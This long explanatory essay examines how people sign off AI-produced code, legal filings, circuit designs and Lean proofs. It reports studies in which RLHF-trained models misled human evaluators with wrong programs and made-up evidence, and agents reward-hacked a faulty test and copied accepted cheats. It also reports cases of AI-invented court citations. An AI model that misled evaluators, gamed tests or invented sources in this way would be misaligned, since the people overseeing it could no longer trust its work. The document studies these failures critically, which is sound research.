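When flaws are rare, a reviewer can have a high false approval rate and still have a good record. Suppose ten in every thousand changes have a serious flaw. A careful reviewer who stops eight of the ten has a false approval rate of 20%, while a reviewer who approves everything unread has a rate of 100%. Yet 99.8% of the careful reviewer's approvals are sound, compared with 99% of the other's. After 100 approvals, the careful reviewer has an 82% chance of having approved no flawed changes, and the other has a 37% chance. A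 manager would need several hundred approvals to tell them apart, even if every flaw were eventually discovered.

### Two experiments from 2024

AI companies commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained further to give answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

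In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged AI-written solutions to difficult coding problems. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own test cases, and earned more for correct and confident judgments. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs written before the model's RLHF training and 47.9% of those written after it, although the model had barely improved at the task. Their verdicts on the trained model's programs were wrong 45.7% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

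The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote and were harder to read. When the students approved a wrong program, they were more often 75% confident than certain.

People could have found these flaws, since a program counted as wrong only if it failed one of the problem's own tests, about 34 on average, which other people had written without a time limit. More time might therefore have prevented many of the false approvals. The training also encouraged this weakness. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings of code, so they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests themselves. A model they rewarded for full correctness misled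 people far less often. Both models were small and there were only ten students, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-4-based critic to write code reviews that would help human reviewers. Contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed it, typically for about 50 minutes per example. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code, but the critic caught substantially more of the bugs than they did. The researchers attributed the reviewers' misses mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and only then to the difficulty of the bugs.

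The critic also raised trivial complaints and reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who started from the critic's draft and edited it were about as thorough as the critic alone and invented fewer problems. The code samples were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread across many parts of a program.

### Reviewing code written with AI help

On GitHub, the only person who examines an agent's change is often the developer who ran the agent. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well people know code they have produced with AI in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chatbot. For a third task, they read only the description. The researchers then put four errors into each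 participant's two programs and five into a ready-made solution to the third task. A typical error changed a plus to a minus or altered a number by one. The participants searched for the errors by reading the code.

| Code | Errors found | Share of markings that were wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2.4% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 3.4% | 2 min 33 s |
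| Not seen before | 66.9% | 12.7% | 4 min 8 s |

People who had worked with the AI knew the code better than a stranger would, but not as well as if they had written it themselves. Many did not notice the difference. Before the search, 18 of 33 people rated their understanding of the two programs the same, and the median rating was the highest possible for both. The loss was small for tasks of this size, since using AI saved about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute to the search.

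This experiment probably overstates how well people check their own work. Participants said they had recognized 59.3% of the errors they found in their self-written code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% of those they found in the AI-assisted code. Memory helps a programmer notice that somebody has altered the code, but not that it contained a mistake from the start, since the programmer may well remember the mistake as correct.

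People have less chance to get to know the code in larger projects. The 33 students in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) built software with AI agents. The median student reported reading 30% of the generated code before saving it to the project, and fifteen reported reading a fifth or less. One blamed a deadline and "the stress of the 100 thousand lines". Most of that code was presumably as unfamiliar to these students as a program was to Oertel's participants when they first saw it.

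### Labels on the code

Who or what reviewers think wrote the code may also influence their review. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, gave 32 practitioners four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated. Eye trackers showed that reviewers looked at labeled passages for longer, by up to 60% in the more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between points suggested that they did not read these passages more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to measure how many the participants found, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped.

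The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used this prompt in their review. Some checked the code against it, as a rough substitute for a specification.

In *Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers varied whether the supposed author was junior or very senior and whether that person had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on the ratings, but engineers rated identical code as slightly better, more readable and more secure when the supposed author was senior. If this also happens in practice, reviewers may be too lenient with AI-written code that a senior engineer submits.

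Butler and colleagues do not give a detection rate either. Some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

### Explanations and wrong advice

An AI system can write a fluent explanation of its work even when the work is wrong. Wen's team also tested this with 35 people, who had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage. The model gave its own answer and argued for it. Reading the passage alone would take about 15 minutes at ordinary speed, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the argument. They accepted 46.7% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained on general human preferences and 70.2% afterward. Its arguments had become more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing.

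*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that fuller explanations increased software engineers' trust in an AI reviewer. The researchers did not test whether the explanations helped anyone recognize bad advice, so the extra trust may have been misplaced. An explanation is more useful if it makes the work easier to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or the stakes were higher.

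Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern when people checked facts in AI-written text (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). People relied too much on an AI assistant that displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Their trust was more appropriate when the assistant showed only search results and evidence. The same could plausibly hold for explanations from the maker of an artifact. Pointing a reviewer to the test that covers a risky case gives them something to check, unlike assuring them that the case was handled carefully.

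Expertise only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

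Part of that fall could reflect the help doctors got from the correct suggestions. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved without AI.

Human review can work very well when the reviewer already knows what the work should contain. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed medical notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was in the room can compare the note with what people said. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing, as with the multiplication left out of Moonwell's code.

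AI help has had mixed results. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), more elaborate forms of AI assistance did no better than simply letting people consult a model. But Jain and colleagues got better results than either humans or AI alone by combining separate human and AI ratings according to how confident the AI was. This probably helps because the human's judgment counts for more where the AI is weak.

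AI help can also give reviewers more to check. In a late 2024 field experiment described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), showing reviewers AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised increased the time they spent looking at a change by 5.5%. The reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The increase disappeared when the company hid the fixes from them unless they asked to see them.

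### What planted flaws can test

Experimenters can only plant flaws that somebody has thought of. Their experiments can therefore show that reviewers miss flaws a competent person could explain, but not how many flaws there are that nobody would recognize. Those would be the clearest cases of people failing to understand the work.

Laboratory reviewers also have good reason to stay alert. Every program in Oertel's search task contained at least four errors, and participants knew to look for them. A reviewer who has just approved a hundred correct changes has much less reason to suspect the next one, and an hour in a laboratory can't reproduce the shift toward approval that Yu and colleagues recorded over seven months. But real reviewers know the project and can ask colleagues, so they may do better with flaws that depend on context. Detection rates from these experiments are therefore better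 for comparing conditions than for predicting how many flaws a real team will miss.

Planted flaws can also differ from natural ones in difficulty. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were harder to spot and more severe than natural bugs in ChatGPT's code. But a person had already caught the natural bugs in the study, so they were probably easier to spot than average.

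Neither Wen and colleagues nor Khojah and colleagues gave some reviewers more time than others on the same task, so their results can't cleanly separate the effects of effort and comprehension. The evidence on how the size of a change affects review is mostly observational. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites studies in which developers merged larger agent-written changes less often. Reviewers may have judged those changes more strictly or given up on them, or the code may have been worse.

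### What AI reviewers catch and what they invent

AI reviewers are now useful, but they miss many defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 584 pull requests from real projects, each with a known defect that a reviewer could in principle have spotted. The best systems found about a third of the defects, while Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%.

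Finding a third of the defects is more impressive than it sounds, because developers had presumably accepted the changes before discovering the problems. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI tools found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions. It also raised many issues that the humans had not, and about 40% of those were meaningful. People and AI systems seem to find different problems, which is a reason to use both.

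False alarms use up the time that AI reviewers are supposed to save. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared its makers' tool with Claude Code on a set of known issues. The makers' tool found 12% to 20% of the issues, and 25% to 38% of its comments matched one. In some configurations, Claude Code found 23% to 29% of the issues, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched one, so a developer would read about 13 comments for each match. Some unmatched comments may be valid points that the benchmark doesn't list. The makers also had an interest in the result.

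Accuracy can be much higher on other kinds of work. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), mathematicians checked 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. This shows that the judge seldom raised false alarms, but not that it caught most errors. AI reviewers also do tedious work that people avoid. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists examined AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One scientist said a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code" in which the AI had reported a serious problem.

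### Blind spots shared by author and reviewer

A second AI reviewer adds little if it misses the same flaws as the first, or as the model that wrote the code. The formula for the probability that two bonds both default also gives the probability that two reviewers both miss a flaw. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, 9% of flaws get past both reviewers. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 19.5% do.

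AI models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Pairs did so more often when both models came from the same developer, and also when both were highly accurate. Using another company's model as the reviewer therefore probably helps, though less than it would if the companies' models failed independently.

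Models can detect some of their own mistakes, however. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers asked models to review the security of 89 of their own programs, each with a mathematically proven security flaw. The models flagged 70 of them, or 79%. Because every program was flawed, the test couldn't measure false alarms, and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Whether a model corrects an error depends partly on whose work the error appears to be. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from somebody else. This blind spot averaged 64.5%. Making the model continue with a phrase that signals a correction reduced it by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge but did not apply it. Reviewing code in a fresh session, where it is presented as somebody else's work, may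 avoid part of the problem.

It may not remove the problem entirely. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a proof grader based on OpenAI's o3 model. The grader misgraded 28.9% of o3's own solutions, compared with 16.9% to 23.3% for other models' solutions. It sometimes gave high marks to proofs that had all the expected parts but rested on a false claim. The grader may share o3's blind spots, but o3's solutions may also be harder to grade than other models' solutions.

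*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a more recent example. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it. OSVerify, a separate AI checking system, then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed it, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three more times without objecting, but OSVerify found a second fatal error. OSVerify may have caught these errors because it checks proofs more carefully or because it has different blind spots, and a single case can't show which.

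Sometimes every reviewer misses a flaw because nobody has told them what the code is supposed to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests with five functions each and one planted bug per function. Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. When the bugs broke rules specific to a business and the reviewers had no specification, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, even with models from several companies. Without a specification, even a more capable model can't reliably guess whether an order of exactly $100 should get a discount.

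### Review inside teams of AI agents

Some developers now have AI agents divide up a project and review one another's parts. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents built on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both.

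Each team had one project manager and eight coders, each with a separate part to write. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. So a model's behavior on its own, or in one team task, was a poor guide to its behavior in another team task.

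Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, with little more success. The cause seems to have been *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it. In the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker for the recommender. The AI model that labeled the behavior also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels.

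Approving eight parts and assuming the whole is safe is a scope failure, and it resembles the division of labor at the rating agencies. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and every agent in a team ran on the same model.

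A wrong approval can also teach other agents that cheating will be accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade code written just to pass that test, but agents could submit correct code that failed it or report the test. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic check had accepted the code. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

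Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, far better than AI reviewers do on ordinary bugs, perhaps because the rule was explicit. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats then cheated too. It is unclear how much of this was imitation, because in another experiment 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work, after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Experiments that changed only the label on a cheat give clearer evidence. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, and still copied it 68% of the time when a note said that an audit had later reversed the acceptance. Withdrawing a mistaken approval therefore left most of its effect in place for agents who could still see the code.

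## Lawyers and engineers signing AI-produced documents and designs

Lawyers and licensed engineers take personal responsibility for what they sign. A court or licensing board can fine them or stop them from practicing if they approve bad work carelessly, so they have a stronger reason to check the work than most programmers on GitHub do. Even so, lawyers have signed hundreds of court filings that cite cases an AI model invented.

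### What a lawyer certifies

In a US federal trial court, a lawyer must sign every written motion filed for a client. Under the rule, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 11*, the lawyer vouches for the document to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Under Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*, a state rule with almost the same wording, the lawyer vouches, among other things, that the document is not meant to harass or delay and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it.

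A lawyer can therefore sign an argument that turns out to be wrong, provided they looked into it properly first. By signing, the lawyer promises that they made this effort, which is much like the reasonable care the Australian court expected of S&P.

### Invented cases in court filings

Language models sometimes make up facts, which courts call *hallucinations*. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the judge and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

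Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. Some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI tools. If he is right, the fall is little evidence that lawyers have started checking more carefully.

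*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Among the American entries involving a lawyer, Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October 12. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate collection of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents, attributes 18 to lawyers and 64 to people without a lawyer.

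Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so these figures can't be converted into rates. The database also leaves out fake citations that no court noticed. Charlotin thinks the total is fairly small.

### A brief whose citations no lawyer had read

*Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) is a disciplinary order that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued on June 3. The clients were three asylum seekers. Their law firm, in Orange, California, had unlicensed law graduates write its briefs, and a lawyer named Mike Sethi signed the ones in this case. The opening brief cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real opinions that did not contain them. The government's lawyers did not point this out in their answer.

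Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed the two cases while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then asked the court to correct "typographical errors" by substituting two real cases with similar names, which did not support the argument either. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded it was possible. He also revealed that no licensed lawyer had read the cases cited in the brief. The lawyers said the firm banned AI and required its writers to check their own citations. The lawyers also said they did not normally recheck those citations themselves.

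The judges stressed that they were not punishing the use of AI. Lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false brief, no matter who or what drafted it. The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practicing before it for six months. It said the penalty was mainly for their repeated false statements about what caused the errors. The court had ruled for the clients seven months before the sanctions.

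This was a failure of effort. Hicks describes a free website where anyone can look up a citation, and a lawyer who looked up either of the two would have learned within a minute or so that something was wrong. Sethi did not need to understand how the AI model worked, or even know that anyone had used one, to check them.

Requiring more signatures doesn't prevent errors if none of the signers checks the document. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, both sides cited nonexistent cases. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer and a local one, and all four had signed the filings, according to FindLaw. In June 2026 the judge removed all four from the case and warned of the risk of "serving as a rubber-stamp", as quoted in 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial*.

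A local lawyer in Delaware said he had received at the last minute a brief that contained invented citations. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken professional rules, but sanctioned only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The leniency is understandable because he accepted responsibility, but it gives local lawyers less reason to refuse to sign a brief they haven't had time to read.

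### Real cases that don't support the argument

The Ninth Circuit thinks *inaccuracies*, in which a brief cites a real case for something the case doesn't establish, may prove more dangerous than invented cases. The court cites tests from 2024 in which two AI tools built for legal research gave false or unsupported answers to 17% and 33% of questions. Because the cited case exists, someone has to read it to find this kind of mistake, not just look up the citation.

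Some mistakes are even harder to find. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest AI models sometimes conceded points that their client did not need to give up. A brief with such a concession can look normal, and a lawyer who knows the client and the case is most likely to catch it.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a reviewer can find an omission, such as a missing precedent, only by redoing the research. This is slightly overstated, since a specialist may notice that a well-known case is missing, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look for such gaps. Still, reading the draft more slowly won't help much. A lawyer who redoes the research could catch the omission but would lose much of the time the AI saved.

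### Contracts and single clauses

An opponent and a judge soon examine a court filing, but a flaw in a contract may go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute years later. The flaw can also lie in how two reasonable clauses interact. For example, a supplier might promise to cover all losses from a data leak, while a clause twenty pages later limits its total liability to one year's fees. A reviewer who approves each clause separately may never consider which one prevails.

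Several tests of AI models on contracts focus on single clauses. *ContractEval* (2025) compared how well 19 models found clauses related to 41 kinds of legal risk. One of its measures was how often a model wrongly answered that the contract had no relevant clause.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a small model for Japanese law that did much better at drafting than at reviewing. In the drafting test, the model wrote whole contracts from a *term sheet*, a list of points the parties have agreed, and scored 0.829 out of 1 for implementing those points. In the review test, it received a scenario and one clause from the other party, and had to list the risks to its client, identify points to negotiate and suggest better wording. It covered only 24% of the items on checklists based on an official commentary. Many of these items concerned later consequences for a startup, such as trouble when selling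 the company.

The two scores measure different things, the drafting test used only six contracts, and another AI model graded the reviews. Still, the gap makes sense because a term sheet specifies what the contract must contain, while a reviewer has no such list of what might go wrong. Practice at spotting planted problems did not help with the commentary's checklists either, which is a reason for caution about experiments that use planted flaws.

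*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) comes closer to testing how clauses fit together. Six models read 119 recent contracts, each with one important clause hidden, and chose among four possible versions of it. They picked the real one 87% of the time, and 93.6% when it was the standard clause for that situation. In a related test, accuracy was about 60% on contracts that the researchers had altered to point the other way. Models may therefore be less reliable on unusual terms, which reviewers most need to notice. As with AI code reviewers, adding a second model would help less than it seems, because the models' errors were correlated (0.54 on average).

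Predicting what the parties agreed is also different from finding a flaw, since the parties may have agreed to a bad clause. Because all three tests score AI models, they provide little evidence about how many flawed contracts a lawyer would approve. Most contracts are private, so researchers can't collect failures as easily as Charlotin collects court decisions.

### Circuits that a computer finds by searching

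An engineer who seals the drawings for a bridge takes responsibility for them, much as a lawyer does for a filing. Chip designs usually go into production without such a seal, but they are a good test case for whether engineers can safely approve a design without a full explanation of how it works.

The radio-frequency chips in phones and radar contain tiny metal patterns that filter signals or pass them between parts of the circuit. Engineers traditionally build these from familiar shapes, such as coils and straight lines, whose behavior they can estimate from formulas. In *inverse design*, they specify the behavior they want and a computer searches for a shape that produces it. In one method, the computer divides the area into small squares, or pixels, and selects which to fill with metal. A grid of 20 by 20 squares allows more than 10¹²⁰ patterns. The computer can't try them all, but a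 neural network trained to predict how a pattern will behave lets it try far more than a full physical simulation would.

In 2024, Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University published an inverse design method for radio-frequency chips. *TACS-RF* (2026) cites this work and a May 2026 paper on multilayer pixelated amplifiers. *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites a 2025 paper from Sengupta's group that demonstrated amplifiers operating between 30 and 120 gigahertz (GHz). The system described in *Alpha-RF* (2026) designs filters in seconds instead of hours, and its filters perform at least as well as those designed by experienced engineers.

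AI-produced designs can look very different from human work. *Microwave Integrated Circuits Design with Relational Induction Neural Network* (2019) compared an AI system's filter and antenna with a professional engineer's. The engineer's designs were regular, with few adjustable dimensions, while the AI system's were irregular and looked more like something that had grown. An engineer may be unable to tell which part of such an irregular design does a particular job.

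Engineers can still use the laws of electromagnetism to calculate what an irregularly shaped circuit will do at any frequency. They may lack a short explanation of why the pattern works, but approving it is not a comprehension failure in the sense used for CDOs or Bybit's transfer.

### Approval by simulation and measurement

The neural network's prediction is the weakest evidence for such a design. A computer that searches many patterns for the best predicted result tends to pick ones whose performance the network overestimates. Engineers therefore check the chosen pattern with a slower simulator that solves the physical equations. They can then build the circuit, send signals into it and measure what passes through and what bounces back.

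Across a 1.2 GHz band centered on 9.1 GHz, the filter in the 2019 comparison had to reflect less than about 3% of a signal's power and pass at least 79%. An engineer can measure both figures without knowing how the pattern produces them.

These measurements cover much more than the same number of software tests would, since a program that works for orders of $99 and $101 can still fail at exactly $100. At ordinary power levels, a metal filter's response to a complicated signal is the sum of its responses to the separate frequencies in it. Losses in the metal also limit how sharply the response can change from one frequency to the next. A few hundred closely spaced measurements can therefore predict the filter's response to almost any signal in the band.

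Amplifiers need more tests because they distort signals at high power, and the simple addition then no longer holds. Even a filter may behave differently when it is hot, old or close to other components.

Manufacturing adds further variation. If 30 randomly chosen chips all pass, an engineer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one chip in ten is faulty. To be equally confident that fewer than about one in a hundred is faulty, the engineer would need to test about 300 chips without a failure.

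*Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) presents an AI method for designing circuit boards. It warns that its simulated results alone are not enough for manufacturing or safety-critical use, which also require expert review, manufacturing checks and physical tests. Papers on new design methods tend to appear soon after the first designs, so they provide little evidence about how often such circuits fail after years of use.

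An explanation would help engineers decide what to test. If they know that a filter depends on a narrow gap between two strips of metal, they can measure what happens when the factory makes the gap slightly too wide. Without that knowledge, they have to vary many dimensions and conditions and may leave out the one that matters. Measurements inside the circuit can supply part of the explanation. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) cites another 2026 study that measured the electric field of a pixelated filter. Such measurements can show where the signal goes as well as what comes out.

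Engineers can therefore reasonably approve a design they can't fully explain if their tests cover the conditions in which people will use it. Covering those conditions is easier for a radio filter than for a contract, partly because the other party to a contract may well search for a situation that its drafters overlooked, as thieves do with smart contracts.

Lawyers can still use some of the method by working through scenarios before they sign. For example, asking what the supplier would owe after a data leak would expose the conflict between the two clauses. But the lawyer would be predicting how a court would read the contract, whereas the engineer can measure the filter.

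## Proof checkers, limits on complexity and liability as supports for sign-off

Measurements can cover most of what a metal filter does, but tests of a program leave gaps. A proof can cover every input. Where nobody can supply a proof, regulators and organizers can restrict what people may submit, limit how much a wrong approval costs, and decide who pays for it.

### What a proof checker guarantees

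A machine-checked proof spells out every step in a formal language so that a program can verify it. Many mathematicians now use a checker called Lean, in which a small trusted program, the *kernel*, checks proofs from untrusted sources (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*, MIT lecture notes). An AI model can try thousands of bad ideas without harm, because the kernel rejects any proof with a gap.

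A reviewer who has such a proof doesn't need to follow it, but still has to read the statement it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of a wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean makes it false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the two-line statement because it is well formed.

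People would soon discover that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. For example, adding a condition that n is also less than 3 would make the theorem true and trivial to prove, since no number meets both conditions. The kernel would then certify the proof as correct, even though the theorem would not apply to any number.

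### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, with progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

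About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and the three withdrawn papers had none. This is weaker evidence for proof checking than it looks, because all three were withdrawn over the same mistake, and a single mistake in a randomly chosen paper would have been in one without Lean code 55% of the time. A better argument for proof checking is that a kernel detects a wrong sign in any step it checks.

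But the code does not always cover the paper's main claim. Xena reports that of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than that. Assuming that a paper's Lean code covers everything in the paper is a scope failure, the same mistake made by users who relied on Balancer's audits.

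Even finding out what a theorem states can take a lot of work. Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully, still lacks many advanced definitions. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of that library. The company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. The meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully.

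According to Xena, the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense, because an accidental error in one definition would probably leave a real group off the list, and the theorem would then be false. But a definition that wrongly added groups to the list would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof doesn't protect against that kind of error.

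Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, to look at the 13 million lines of code. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that trusting a result because Lean has checked it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such results, but does not think he knows they are true until he has studied them. The objection is serious if the purpose of mathematics is understanding, but it matters less for sign-off, where a reviewer often needs only good reason to think the work is sound. Anyone with a large enough computer can also repeat Lean's check, whereas the Australian councils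 had no way to repeat S&P's.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal languages. But they think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage, and that some calls to formalize everything as fast as possible might encourage this.

### Software with proofs

For a program, the statement to prove is its specification. In early 2026, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved facts about it in Lean. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), described the result as "Not tested. Proved." in the talk *Lean*.

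One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is useful but not sufficient on its own, because a program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy it. The proofs in lean-zip also cover the standard compression method.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the lean-zip library. Its author removed the proofs and documentation so that the attacking Claude agent would not know the code was supposed to be correct. The agent then set up more than 105 million fuzzing runs, which found no memory faults in the library's own code. This is partly because the Lean language rules out many such faults, even in code without a proof.

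The agent did find two bugs in code that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the part of the program that opens archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. It let a small, misleading file crash the program. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. Proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime works.

Anthropic and the company Theorem have proved narrower facts about much more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (2026) explains that the project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. A program turned each test into a specification that, in essence, the test always passes, so no input causes a crash. Claude then wrote a proof for Rocq, another proof checker. When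 it found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the new version. The work covered 239 entry points, the places where other software can call a library, and uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing would be unlikely to reach.

Because no person or AI model wrote these specifications by hand, Claude could not make its task easier by choosing a weak one. The tradeoff is a modest guarantee, since a payroll program that never crashes can still pay everyone the wrong amount. A fuzz test also calls a library only in particular ways, and *Pre-QED* proposes replacing such tests with models of every permitted way to use the library. The researchers have published these models for 29 libraries.

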